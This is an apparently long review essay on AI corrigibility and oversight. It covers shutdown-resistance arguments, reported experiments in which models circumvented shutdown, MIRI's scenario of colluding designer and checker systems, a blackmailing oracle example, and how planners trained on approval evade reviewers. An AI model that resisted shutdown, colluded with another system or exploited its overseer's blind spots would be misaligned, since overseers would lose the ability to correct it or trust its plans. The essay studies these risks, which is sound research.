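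Thornley discusses a similar problem. An agent that earns money for its user can work or steal. Working brings in $1 today, with a 1% chance of shutdown tonight, while stealing brings in $2 and raises that chance to 99%. If the agent is still running tomorrow, it earns another $100. The user can expect about $100 if it works and $3 if it steals. But under Neutrality+, the agent adds its total earnings with shutdown to its total without, comparing 1 + 101 with 2 + 102, so it steals. Thornley replies that the agent will at least let people shut it down, and they can then retrain it to care about not stealing. This is reasonable if the harm is a small theft, but less so if the agent can do something irreversible on its first day.

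Thornley's agents may also manage the news, for example by building a robot in advance that will resist shutdown if a coin lands a certain way. He argues that such arrangements will usually take too many resources to be worthwhile. Someone could also exploit the gaps in an agent's preferences through a series of trades, each acceptable by itself, that leaves it paying for something it could have had for free. The agent might then fill in the gaps to protect itself. Thornley answers that it can instead make a plan for the whole series of trades and stick to it.

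*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also arrives at gaps in preferences, but by a different route. It treats shutdown as a special case of a game in which an AI tries to serve a person's preferences without knowing exactly what they are. It adds a yes-or-no shutdown instruction to every act, and requires that preferences about the instruction and about everything else be independent.

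Whether the loss of performance is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without such training. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, gives one argument that they will resist. The argument starts with a reward function that fits everything in an agent's training and makes shutdown the best choice in some new situation. The reward for shutting down is then swapped with the reward for another unfamiliar state, one that the agent could keep returning to. The new function fits the training just as well, because neither state occurred in training. But if the agent gives enough weight to later rewards, shutdown is no longer the best choice. Each such state allows another swap, so if there are many of them, only a small share of the functions that fit the training favour shutdown.

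Thorstad objects that this matters only if an agent is equally likely to learn any of those functions. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes is unlikely to steal an unattended albino snake, even if she has never seen one before. He thinks language models generalise in a similar way, so an agent that has learned to honour requests to shut down in familiar situations will probably honour them in new ones.

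Thorstad also thinks that a request changes the agent's reasons. His dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk than leave it, but drops it when he asks. An agent that would rather keep working may prefer to stop once asked, since the request is a sign that something is going wrong. This assumes that the agent cares about what people want, or at least about the harm they fear. Thorstad says that anyone who expects a catastrophe has to argue that the agent won't care.

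Experiments give some support to both sides. As Thorstad reports, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown lowered this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else, Grok 4 still resisted in 2% of runs. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three models stopped resisting altogether once someone explained how to shut down or why they should. Much of the resistance therefore seems to come from unclear instructions. But shutdown only kept these models from finishing a few maths problems, so the experiments don't show what a system with a strong goal of its own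 would do.

### Whether corrigibility conflicts with hard goals

Researchers at MIRI expect resistance to grow as systems become more capable. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reproduces their argument from the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They start from the fact that nearly any goal is easier to reach if nobody changes it. An agent that wants to fill the world with titanium cubes has a reason to keep that goal, because otherwise there will be fewer cubes.

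Like Soares, MIRI expects a system that is good at getting round obstacles to treat its programmers' safeguards as obstacles. MIRI calls corrigibility "anti-natural" because it requires a system to stop looking for a way round an obstacle when that obstacle is a person trying to correct it. Training might teach the system to stop in familiar cases, but MIRI expects the habit to be brittle and to fail as the system becomes more intelligent. It predicts that trying to make a system both very capable and very corrigible will probably spoil one quality or both.

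MIRI's evidence comes partly from failed attempts to solve the shutdown problem. Its researchers held workshops with mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, and nobody found a really good idea. They reason that if there were a natural design for a correctable agent, it would probably have a simple counterpart in their small models. But they admit that the problem has received far less work than string theory, so a few unsuccessful workshops are fairly weak evidence that no solution exists.

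Max Harms, who also works at MIRI, agrees that corrigibility conflicts with other goals, and concludes that the agent shouldn't have any other goals. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes systems whose overriding objective is to empower designated people, called principals, to guide, correct and control them. If a principal asks such a system for a bridge, it will work around a missing girder because the principal wants a bridge. If the principal then tells it to stop, it no longer has a reason to continue. An agent that wanted the bridge for its own sake would still have a reason to continue, however much it also valued obedience.

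Harms gives two reasons why corrigibility might be an easier training target than human values. He thinks it is a simpler idea, so training is more likely to get close to it. Small errors may also get corrected, because a mostly corrigible agent will help its principals find and repair its remaining faults, whereas an agent that is mostly interested in paperclips will try to stay that way. Harms accepts that a fully corrigible system would be dangerous in the wrong hands. It would build a biological weapon if its principal asked for one, after checking that he understood the consequences.

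The proposal remains largely untested. Harms told Wilbin in an October 2025 interview that essentially no empirical work had followed from it. Jeremy Gillen, who argued against Harms in *AI Corrigibility Debate Max Harms vs Jeremy Gillen*, doubts that aiming for corrigibility alone would make a superintelligent system behave better on an early attempt. Harms has since written that conversations with Gillen and others led him to notice flaws in his approach.

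Much of the disagreement is about what training produces. If a system learns to build bridges only because its principals ask for them, Harms's reply to MIRI works. But if thousands of difficult building jobs also give it a second goal of finishing bridges, MIRI's argument applies again. Harms hopes that such a system would still be corrigible enough to let people remove the second goal, while MIRI expects it to protect that goal.

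A corrigible system might also have to write the bridge machine's list. It would leave out the concrete block and would probably include the pauses. But the machine still couldn't respond to the red button, so the system would have deployed an agent that doesn't obey shutdown commands, which the fourth condition of Soares and colleagues forbids. To meet that condition, the system would need to get someone to fit a relay between the machine's memory and its motors before the work began.

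## What can be learned from reading a plan

If nobody fits the relay, the engineer can still read the list before the work starts and refuse to let the machine begin. To refuse the right lists, she has to be able to tell what they will do, and judging one line at a time isn't enough. A household robot might have this list for the evening:

1. Take the flat battery out of the smoke alarm.
2. Put a pan of oil on the stove to heat.
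3. Go out and buy a new battery.

A robot might plan to heat oil, then leave the kitchen to buy and fit a battery. Each action is harmless by itself, but together they could burn the house down. The same errands would be safe if the robot bought and fitted the battery before heating the oil, and then stayed in the kitchen.

A list of 10,000 actions contains about 50 million pairs and 167 billion sets of three. At one a second, day and night, the engineer would need 19 months to consider every pair and more than 5,000 years to consider every set of three. She can avoid nearly all of this work by going through the list once and recording the situation after each line, for example that the alarm is dead, the stove is on and nobody is home. But her record will contain only what she thought to include. Suppose the agent plans to stack girders near the edge of a riverbank at line 900, dig a drainage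 trench behind them at line 2,400, and start driving piles close by at line 3,100. If she records where the girders are but not the load on the soil, she will approve all three steps because each looks ordinary, and the bank may slide into the river.

### A plan drawn at random

She may have reason to expect trouble before she reads a single line. Bensinger's claim that the danger lies in action sequences rests on a thought experiment about a plan that somebody draws at random. The target is a technology far beyond what people can build now, such as software that runs a copy of a human brain at high speed. In Bensinger's essay for MIRI, the argument runs roughly as follows:

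1. Someone draws a plan at random from all the plans that can be written in some formal language, with short plans more likely than long ones. All anyone knows about the plan is that it would succeed.
2. The target is so hard that a successful plan usually has to acquire a great deal of knowledge and technology, enough to do many other dangerous things.
3. A plan is more likely to succeed if it also gathers as many resources as possible and removes potential threats.
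4. People are made of usable matter, and they need food, water, air and sunlight that the plan could put to other uses. They are also a threat, because they could build a rival AI.
5. Carrying out the plan would therefore very probably kill everyone.

Bensinger allows for exceptions but thinks the conclusion holds for the vast majority of such plans. The argument doesn't require the plan to have a hostile author, or any author.

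What can be inferred about a plan depends mostly on the condition that it succeeds. Suppose a planner can either buy what it needs or seize it, and only one in 1,000 of its possible plans involves seizing. The share of successful plans that involve seizing then depends on how much seizing raises the chance of success.

| Task and planner | Plans that seize | Success if they seize | Success if they buy | Seizing plans among the successful ones |
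|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 1 in 1,000 | 60% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Hard task | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 1 in 10 million | 99% |
| Hard task, milder planner | 1 in 10 million | 1% | 1 in 10 million | 1% |

These numbers are invented, but they show that the engineer learns almost nothing about whether a plan is ruthless from its success on an easy task. If the task is hard, success may make it almost certain that the plan is ruthless, unless the planner rarely considered ruthless plans to begin with.

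It is therefore important whether real planners resemble the one in the second row or the one in the third. Bensinger thinks current machine learning is on track to produce systems that are, in the ways that matter, more like random plans than like the plans of a civilisation of brilliant humans. In his view, people's plans are comparatively safe because of complicated machinery in the human brain. Developers would have to reproduce that machinery in detail or invent something else that keeps plans within a much narrower range.

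Critics of the essay objected that no training method draws at random. The usual method, gradient descent, changes a network in small steps that reduce its errors, and it heavily favours some solutions over others. One can describe any planner as a random draw from some distribution, so calling a planner "random" is uninformative without specifying the distribution and how it differs from the human one. The critics also pointed out that language models learn from human writing, which contains a vast number of plans. A planner trained on them might consider seizing a neighbour's steel about as rarely as human engineers do.

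Bensinger anticipated part of this. He argues that a system can model people without being like them, just as a weather model needn't be like a cloud. He expects that a system that imitated humans well enough to produce brain emulations would still be an alien process that is good at imitation. A defender of the essay suggested dropping the random draw and saying only that biology and culture give human plans special features that neural networks' plans will lack.

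That version is more plausible but weaker. A planner can differ from people in many ways without being much more ruthless, and the table shows that the result may depend on whether it proposes seizing things once in a thousand plans or once in ten million. Bensinger's essay gives reasons to worry about that rate but no way to estimate it. The premise about hard tasks seems sounder, since it holds for any planner that searches widely enough.

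### Asking an oracle for a cure

Bensinger's argument is about a plan that nobody knows anything about except that it works. An overseer who reads the plan knows more. The optimistic researcher in Raemon's dialogue relies on this when he proposes to read the oracle's plans for curing cancer and discard the unfriendly ones.

In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Wentworth asks Raemon to imagine a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. He thinks that most plans near the top work through consequentialism, which here means choosing actions by their results, and through acquiring resources, and that most of these acquire resources in ways that conflict with human values. He reasons that consequentialism is simple to specify while human values are complicated, so a plan that is merely effective takes fewer bits to describe than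 one that also respects everything people care about.

Each extra bit in a description halves the share of plans that meet it. If respecting human values took 40 more bits, about one effective plan in a trillion would do so, and a researcher reading one plan a minute would need about two million years to find one. Wentworth gives no such number, but he expects most plans to fail and most of those that work to involve seeking power. He says people instead imagine getting 100 plans of which perhaps half are reasonable.

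Reading also has to be very accurate when safe plans are rare. Suppose one working plan in 1,000 is safe, and a researcher recognises every safe plan and rejects 99% of the unsafe ones. Out of 1,000 plans, he will approve the safe one and about ten unsafe ones, so an approved plan has only a 9% chance of being safe. To raise this to 50%, he would have to reject 99.9% of the unsafe plans.

Ngo replied by asking what happens to the dialogue if one replaces "cure cancer" throughout with another task. He listed nine versions: beating a chess grandmaster, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, solving the Riemann hypothesis (a conjecture connected with prime numbers), founding a billion-dollar company, curing cancer, founding a ten-trillion-dollar company, taking over the United States, solving the alignment problem, and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure for every task,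 but it clearly fails for chess, because chess programs beat grandmasters without seeking power. Ngo thought it very likely fails for the poem, and guessed that it fails for the Riemann hypothesis. He was willing to concede it for the galaxy. He asked why curing cancer, one of the five tasks in between, should count as dangerous.

One answer in the thread was that a task's danger depends on how difficult it is and how entangled it is with the rest of the world. Solving the Riemann hypothesis is difficult but involves only mathematics. Running a company is both difficult and entangled, since it has competitors, and a system that can work out how to outwit competitors isn't far from noticing that it could outwit people in general. This leaves a form of Ngo's question unanswered, because it is still unclear why danger should begin at this level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times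 as much. Another participant admitted that nobody knows the exact threshold.

Another answer concerned what the system can propose. A chess program is safe partly because its programmers could fully describe the space it searches, which contains only board positions. A general oracle asked for the plan most likely to win might search beyond the board. One commenter imagined it telling its user to begin by asking the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went. A reviewer reading this plan would see only small talk, but the grandmaster would realise that the oracle knows about an affair and will reveal it if he wins, so he would try to lose as gracefully as he can.

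If the oracle could return only legal chess moves, the reviewer could check the whole plan in seconds. She might not know whether the moves were good, but she would know that the worst that could happen if she followed them was losing the game. A simple program can likewise check each step of a proof written in a formal language. For cancer, it is much harder to think of a similar restriction that would still leave enough actions to find a cure.

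Several people told Ngo that a sufficiently powerful system would be dangerous even at chess, since it might drug its opponent or armour its own servers. He agreed, but thought that because a very capable agent would do undesirable things when given almost any task, we can learn little from its behaviour about the first system able to do a particular task. He hoped that the first systems to do groundbreaking science would be much worse at taking over the world than at science. Humans, he noted, took over the world before solving the Riemann hypothesis, because evolution shaped human intelligence more for building civilisations than for mathematics. Engineers might produce systems with the opposite strengths by training them on science.

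Ngo's substitutions show that Wentworth's argument is incomplete, though they don't refute it. The argument needs a premise about how much ruthless methods help with a given task. The easy and hard tasks in the table differ in how much these methods help.

### Whether checking is easier than planning

Yudkowsky is more pessimistic about reading plans. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, which he first published in 2022, is a numbered list of reasons to expect catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AGI). In item 30, he claims that there is no "pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable" that people could use to save the world safely, but only after checking it. If people can't already perform a pivotal act themselves, he argues, the AI must know something they don't, at least that a certain action sequence leads to the world they want. They therefore won't know enough to work out all the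 results of that sequence. He adds that if someone can fully understand all the effects of an AI's plans beforehand, the AI must be much weaker than humans in that field.

The list also includes the example of showing an air conditioner's design to people in the thirteenth century. They could examine every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design uses regularities of nature they haven't discovered. Similarly, the engineer might understand every movement of the machine's arm but not know what a new kind of cement does to the river.

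Item 26 concerns people who can see what a system is planning by examining its internal workings. If they found that a system of medium strength was planning to kill everyone, they could decline to run it. But according to MIRI, this wouldn't teach them how to build a stronger system without such a plan, and a less careful developer might build a dangerous one two years later. The engineer is in a similar position when she refuses a list that would cause a landslide, because she still doesn't have a bridge.

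In item 30, Yudkowsky concludes rather quickly that people can't check what they don't already know. Someone who would struggle to factor 8,051 can confirm in a minute that it equals 83 × 97. He could reply that multiplication tests only one property of the answer, whereas the overseer of a powerful plan has to consider all its results. How far people can check a plan therefore depends on how many of its results matter, and on whether anyone can say in advance which ones.

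In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano argues that Yudkowsky's claim is probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He writes that practical experience in research and development suggests the opposite, because in virtually every field "verification is much, much easier than generation". He also rejects the idea that safety depends on a single pivotal act, since many smaller contributions could reduce the risk and people might be able to check each one.

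Computer hardware illustrates his point. Hardly anyone could design a graphics chip, but a customer can run programs on one and measure how fast they finish. However, the customer is testing a finished chip rather than reading a design. Many of the most convincing cases of easy checking involve trying the thing out, but the engineer can't build the bridge to decide whether to approve the list. She can build a scale model or run a simulation, but either will test only the features of the river that she has copied.

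Help may also make checking easier. Large programs usually contain bugs that their reviewers miss. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike suggests having another language model point out possible bugs. It is much easier for a person to judge whether a suspected bug is real than to find it. Similarly, a second program could mark lines 900, 2,400 and 3,100 for the engineer and explain why the bank might give way.

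This works only if the second program reports what it finds. Item 35 of MIRI's list describes a system that secretly aims to make staples and designs a dangerous machine, while another system that secretly aims to make paperclips checks the design. The designer could promise the checker a share of the universe for approving the design, and the checker might accept if it could verify the promise. The engineer's bridge software is probably far too simple to make such a deal, but the example shows that a second system's check is less reliable when both systems may have hidden goals.

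In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth disagrees with Christiano about how easy checking is in ordinary life. His examples are things in his house, such as his keyboard, desk and refrigerator. He believes that if he researched one of them thoroughly, he would usually find avoidable faults that he had never noticed but would gladly have paid to fix. Manufacturers have little reason to remove faults that buyers don't notice. He expects research that people delegate to AI systems to have similar faults, since people won't know what to look at.

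His other examples are about how hard it can be to say what one wants to check. If he pays a contractor to write part of an app, tools can prove that the program meets a formal description, but writing the description may take as much work as writing the program. Or suppose 100 workers each make one part of an expensive product that works only if every part does, and the launch fails. A worker who made one connector may be unable to tell, even afterwards, whether he did his job correctly. If the bridge sags in its third winter, the engineer could have the same trouble working out which of the 10,000 lines caused it.

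Mathematicians use NP for the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most of them believe that some of these problems are much harder to solve than to check. But Wentworth argues that most practical problems aren't in NP. He couldn't, for example, write a formula that is true only if a particular refrigerator is the best one for his long-term values. A commenter replied that this is a different kind of difficulty, because the hard problems mathematicians study can be solved by a slow method, while nobody has any method for computing the best refrigerator.

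Christiano and Wentworth disagree partly because they are addressing different claims. Christiano claims that checking is easier than producing, which could be true even if checking were very hard. Wentworth may have missed a dozen faults in his refrigerator, but he would presumably find it harder to build a better one than to discover them. His examples are better evidence against the stronger claim that a buyer who spends an hour on a product will notice what matters. The overseer of a dangerous plan needs that stronger claim to be true, because she could still miss the plan's faults even if checking it is easier than writing it.

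On the other hand, she doesn't have to assess every plan correctly. If she doesn't understand a line, she can ask for an explanation or refuse the list, though she will reject some good plans this way, perhaps including the best ones. The dangerous lines are those she wrongly believes she understands, like the question about Madrid. Expert readers make such mistakes even when nobody is trying to mislead them. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw.

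### What no general check can do

There is also a limit that doesn't depend on how clever the overseer is. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026), considers an agent 𝒜 that may have had its safeguards overwritten, and an environment ℰ in which it acts. Let *B* be some behaviour that violates corrigibility, such as disabling the off switch. He defines

EVERBAD = {⟨𝒜, ℰ⟩ : Pr[𝒜 in ℰ ever triggers *B*] > 0},

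which is the set of all pairs of agent and environment that have any chance of ever producing *B*. He proves that no program can take an arbitrary pair and always answer correctly whether it belongs to this set.

The proof uses the halting problem, the task of determining whether an arbitrary program will ever finish. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. For any program *P*, one can build an agent that does nothing except run *P* in its memory and, if *P* finishes, disable its off switch. The agent violates corrigibility if and only if *P* finishes. A program that could correctly check every agent for corrigibility would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such program can exist.

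For example, *P* could look for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and finish when it finds one. To certify this agent, a checker would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have been working on since 1742.

Some agents can still be checked under the theorem. For example, anyone can certify an agent whose only instruction is to halt. Real computers also have limited memory, so in principle a checker could follow a program until it either finished or returned to an earlier state and began to loop. But a gigabyte of memory has about 2 to the power of eight billion possible states, so this is impractical. Nayebi also shows that consulting oversight schemes such as debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge, doesn't remove the limit.

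He concludes that overseers can either accept only the kinds of agent they know how to check, settle for statistical guarantees, or rely on layers of incentives, detection and response. One way to make checking possible is to ask only whether *B* can occur within a fixed number of steps, *H*. If nothing is random, a checker can run the agent in a model of its environment for *H* steps and see whether *B* occurs. If there is randomness, the checker can work through every possible sequence of random outcomes.

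Nayebi states that over such a horizon a randomised check can also be fast, running in time that grows only as a power of the length of the description. This seems too strong if the probability of a violation has to be exactly zero. Suppose the environment shows the agent a random string of 100 zeros and ones, and the agent disables its switch only if the string satisfies a certain complicated formula. There may be one such string or none. A million test runs would almost certainly miss a single bad string, and computer scientists know no fast way to rule one out for every formula. Sampling can give good evidence that violations are uncommon, which is a weaker but often useful result. Nayebi adds that an auditor could learn whether an agent was safe without seeing its inner workings, which a company might want to keep secret.

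Nayebi's checker needs both a description of the agent and ℰ, which here is a model of the site that gives the result of every action. The bridge machine's list seems to suit this kind of check because it ends after 10,000 actions, but it describes only the agent. The engineer has to supply ℰ herself, just as she needed a theory of the river to check the garden rule. If her model has rock where the river has clay, the checker may certify a bridge that is safe in the model but will fall down at the real site.

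She also has to decide how long to keep checking after the machine stops. If water slowly washes the gravel from under a pier, the bridge may collapse five years after action 10,000. If her horizon ended with the last action, she would miss the collapse.

A finite list of actions can start something with no fixed end. Suppose a robot's list consists of 400 keystrokes that type a short program into an office computer and start it. The robot finishes within a few minutes, and an observer could read all 400 keystrokes faster than that. But the program may run for years, and its effects could be as hard to predict as those of any program. The same is true of a list that ends with posting a letter, since the recipient may do almost anything.

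### Plans selected for approval

The engineer will probably read more than one list, and what she approves may affect what she receives next. For example, a firm might train its planner to produce more lists like those she accepted and fewer like those she refused. In the oracle dialogue, Raemon worried that training an oracle to give only reasonable-seeming plans might make it produce deceptive ones.

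Training a planner on a reviewer's approval can make the signs she looks for less informative. Suppose half of all plans are sound, and that 80% of the sound ones come with a page of safety calculations, compared with 10% of the unsound ones. A plan with such a page then has an 89% chance of being sound, so the reviewer reasonably starts to prefer plans that have one. Once the planner learns to attach a page to every plan, a plan with a page has only a 50% chance of being sound, and the reviewer has more to read.

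Item 27 of MIRI's list describes a similar problem for tools that detect bad intentions in an AI's thoughts. Training a system against such a detector partly improves its thoughts and partly makes its bad intentions harder to detect. To see how both happen at once, suppose the planner starts with 100 harmful plans for every 100 sound ones. Half of the harmful plans do their damage during the work, and the engineer catches 90% of these. The other half do their damage after the last action, and she catches only 10% of them. She approves every sound plan, and in each new round the planner submits plans in the same proportions as those she approved in the previous round.

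| Round | Harmful plans for every 100 sound ones | Share of harmful plans she catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50% |
| 2 | 50 | 18% |
| 3 | 41 | 11% |

The planner improves quickly at first and then slowly. By the third round, nearly all the remaining harmful plans are of the kind that the person reading them is bad at noticing. She finds fault with a quarter of all plans in the first round and only about 3% in the third. If she judged only by that drop, she might conclude that the planner had become almost safe, but 29% of the third-round plans are still harmful.

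This can happen without the planner intending to deceive anyone, because the firm does the selecting. A planner that models its reviewer could go further and search for whatever she overlooks. MIRI points out that human raters make regular, predictable errors, so a system that learns perfectly what they approve will also learn their errors. If the engineer never checks what happens after the last action, a good enough model of her will include that omission.

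She could keep one test out of the training. A colleague could examine a sample of the lists for damage after the work ends, and never share the results with the planner or the people who train it. His findings would stay informative because nothing had selected the plans to pass his test. But the firm could use his findings only to decide whether to keep the planner, not to improve it. If the firm kept building new planners until one passed, it would be selecting for his approval too.

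Repeated attempts can have the same effect. Suppose the engineer catches a certain harmful plan 90% of the time, and the planner submits a slightly different version after each refusal. If she judges each version afresh, she has an 88% chance of approving at least one of the first twenty. She would do better to keep a record of her refusals and ask for a different planner after the third or fourth.

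## What oversight gains from knowing the plan

The engineer gains the most from reading a plan before the work starts, because she can still refuse it or ask for changes. If the plan includes swinging a girder over the footpath on Thursday, she can send it back to the planner with the footpath marked as forbidden, and read the new plan. If the planner offers plans for five different bridges, she can choose the one she prefers. These options give her a small range of control, but she has to read the plans to use it, because otherwise she would be choosing blindly.

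Once the machine is running, the list is useful mainly if she has some way to stop it. She can look up which lines leave a load in the air and cut the power only when nothing is hanging. She can also mark the lines that nobody could undo, such as blasting away a rock ledge, and be on site before the machine reaches them. And she can compare the site with the plan. If three piers should be standing by noon on Wednesday and she counts two, she knows something has gone wrong, but the machine will carry on unless she cuts the power. To change the plan instead of just stopping the machine, she needs a planner that can start from a site with one pier missing.

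After the task, the list helps her find out what went wrong. If the bridge sags, she should suspect the planner or its theory of the river if a record of the arm's movements matches the list, and the machine if it doesn't. The comparison comes too late to prevent the sag, but it helps her decide whose list to accept next time.

### What approval costs when plans change

An agent that replans takes up more of its overseer's time. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps. If the agent makes one plan and keeps to it, the overseer approves once. If it makes a new plan every ten steps and she must approve each one, she does so 100 times. The table assumes that each step succeeds 99.9% of the time and that work stops for 15 minutes while she considers each plan.

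| New plan every | Approvals | Time spent waiting | Chance that every step in one plan works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 100 | 25 hours | 99% |
| 100 steps | 10 | 2.5 hours | 90% |
| 1,000 steps | 1 | 15 minutes | 37% |

An agent that gets only one approval can't adapt when something fails along the way, which will probably happen. If it stops for approval 100 times, it rarely goes far on a false assumption, but it spends a full day waiting.

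The amount of reading may grow even faster than the waiting. If each plan covers only the next ten steps, the overseer reads 1,000 lines in total but never sees where the task is heading. If each plan covers all the remaining steps, she reads 1,000 + 990 + … + 10 = 50,500 lines. Software could highlight the changed lines, but an earlier change may make an unchanged line dangerous. She may also stop reading carefully. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026), a paper about where control lies in AI agents, describes how people can keep their formal role in a decision but no longer control it effectively.

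She could save time by approving limits instead of plans. The agent could replan freely as long as it kept loads away from the footpath and stayed within a budget for steel, and it would ask her only about plans that broke a limit. If five of the 100 plans did, she would have only five to approve. But she would no longer know the agent's plan when it stayed within the limits, and that plan could still be harmful.

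Another compromise is to approve one plan and let the agent revise it freely. OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* describes this arrangement for Codex, a programming agent that writes a detailed plan the user can check before a long job begins. The instructions call the plan a "living document" and tell Codex to revise it as it makes discoveries. They also tell it to settle ambiguities by itself and start each new stage without asking. OpenAI reports that very similar instructions have kept Codex working for more than seven hours from a single prompt. By the sixth hour, it may be following a plan quite different from the one the user approved.

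In return, the agent has to log every decision with its reasons, save its work often, and include a way to retry or reverse risky steps. Much of the oversight therefore happens after the work is done. This suits software, where a programmer can usually restore an earlier version, better than physical work such as altering a riverbank, which is often harder to undo.

### The 2023 argument for readable plans

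Reading an agent's plan is useful only if the agent will carry it out. The bridge machine carries out its plan by definition. In 2023 the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that a new kind of AI system would also act on plans that people could read, and that this would make a catastrophe much less likely.

A language agent consists of a large language model, a program trained to produce text, and files that record the agent's beliefs, desires and plans in ordinary sentences. In Smallville, a simulated town, every resident is a language agent. A program feeds a resident's important memories into the language model, which writes a plan for the next day. The resident follows the plan or revises it as things happen. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up intending to run in a local election and spent the day asking for votes. Anyone who opened his files could have read what he planned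 to do.

According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, the architecture enforces the role of these sentences, so an overseer can learn an agent's goal and plan by reading them. If the plan involves seizing power, she can disable the agent. She could even leave the reading to a weaker AI system.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini illustrated how much this might matter with figures Carlsmith published in 2021. Assuming that somebody builds artificial general intelligence, Carlsmith gave a 40% probability that safe systems are much harder to build than equally useful unsafe ones, 65% that some systems then seek power, 40% that they go on to disempower humanity permanently, and 95% that this would be a catastrophe. Multiplied together, these give about a 10% chance of such a catastrophe. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cut the first and third figures tenfold and halved the second, which gives 0.05%. With milder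 cuts they got 1.9%. Only the third cut rests on readable plans, and by itself it would lower the total from 10% to 1%.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini considered the objection that the language model might have its own goal and write a plan that secretly served it. They replied that nobody tells the model that its outputs drive an agent, so it wouldn't know how to steer one. They also argued that because the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) don't change while the agent runs, it could pursue a long scheme only by leaving notes in the agent's memory, where people could read them. A second objection was that language models sometimes give reasons other than the ones that led to their answers. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that the experiments showing this had used biased prompts, and that they couldn't reproduce the effect with GPT-4, then a leading model.

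Their reply about what the model knows is much weaker now. As *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* describes, developers increasingly train models on long series of actions with software tools, and the prompts describe those tools. The training and the prompts both clearly indicate that the model's outputs drive an agent. The point about memory has held up better, provided somebody reads and understands the notes.

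### Whether agents do what their plans say

Researchers have since tested whether a written plan governs what an agent does. In the simplest case, an agent writes down its next step and then acts. *PACT* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that operate a phone by looking at its screen. One agent wrote that it would tap a visible plus button, but launched an app instead.

Cai and colleagues collected 23 screens on which a model had stated a valid plan and then taken an incompatible action. When they gave the model the same screen and written plan again, it chose a correct action in 13 of the 23 cases, so the same plan had led it to two different actions. Versions with additional training got 22 or 23 right. This sample can't be used to estimate how often the model fails in general, because they selected only screens on which it had failed.

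They also tested the models on 8,444 screens from a standard collection. When the original model was given only the overall goal, its actions matched its stated plans in 83.7% of the cases that a program could check, and their training raised this to 89.7%. When the models were also given an instruction for each step, training raised the rate only from 86.4% to 87.6%. If mismatches were independent, the chance of ten matching actions in a row would be 17% at the lowest of these rates and 34% at the highest.

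A model rewarded for making its plans and actions agree may learn to write plans that justify its wrong actions. Cai and colleagues therefore compared each plan with a reference answer. If the plan was right and the action wrong, their training corrected only the action. Agreement still didn't guarantee a good plan. On 24 screens from a set of difficult cases, the fully trained model's action matched its plan every time, but the plan was right on only 18.

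*Say One Thing, Do Another?* (2025) found that gaps between reasoning and action were common on three sets of phone tasks. Larger models had fewer gaps, but size alone didn't remove them.

Part of the gap may come from how researchers measure it. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) used a program to search free text for a model's conclusion, and found that the model's action contradicted that conclusion in 26.4% of cases for one model and 22.0% for another. When the models had to put their decision in a marked field, the rates fell to 0.7% and 1.8%. The free text had mentioned several possible actions, and the program often mistook one of them for the decision. The large-scale figures from Cai and colleagues may also overstate the gap, because they depend on a program that extracts plans from text. People helped to check the smaller sets of screens. An overseer who wants to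 know an agent's next action should probably require it to state the action in a marked field rather than infer it from free text.

An agent has more chances to depart from a plan when the plan covers a whole task. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026), three language models planned tasks such as repairing software, using websites and moving objects around a simulated house. A general-purpose program then kept the plan visible while prompting the model for one action at a time. A checker counted the plan as followed if every step it could score occurred in the right order, with any number of extra actions in between.

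On three of the four sets of tasks, the models followed between 12% and 45% of their plans, depending on the model and the tasks. (The paper's abstract gives the lower end as 22%, but its detailed results include a model at 12%.) On the fourth set, they followed 42% to 68%. The models followed longer plans less often. On one set of website tasks, DeepSeek-V4 followed 73% of its plans with fewer than four steps, but only 6% of those with more than ten.

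These departures aren't necessarily bad behaviour. This measure also counts an agent as breaking its plan if it skips a search because it has already found the answer. But an overseer who approved a twelve-step plan would still have been wrong to expect the agent to carry out those twelve steps.

Oota and colleagues also built programs that enforce the form of a plan. One has the model write a complete plan and then follows it without replanning, much like a fixed-plan agent. Others revise the plan after each step, divide the task among several workers, or carry out several plans and keep the most promising run. With such programs, success rose from 48% to 92% in the simulated house and from 36% to 44% on software repairs, so enforcement doesn't have to make an agent worse at its task. But the method that worked best in the house was carrying out several plans and keeping one result, which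 isn't possible when the agent acts on something that exists only once, such as a river.

Agents also depart from plans that people write for them. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs of a programming agent whose standard instructions were to find the relevant code, reproduce the fault, repair it and test the repair. They call such a plan "advisory" because nothing makes the agent follow it. Some models kept closely to the order, while others often skipped reproducing the fault. Compliance was 13% lower on average on a harder set of problems.

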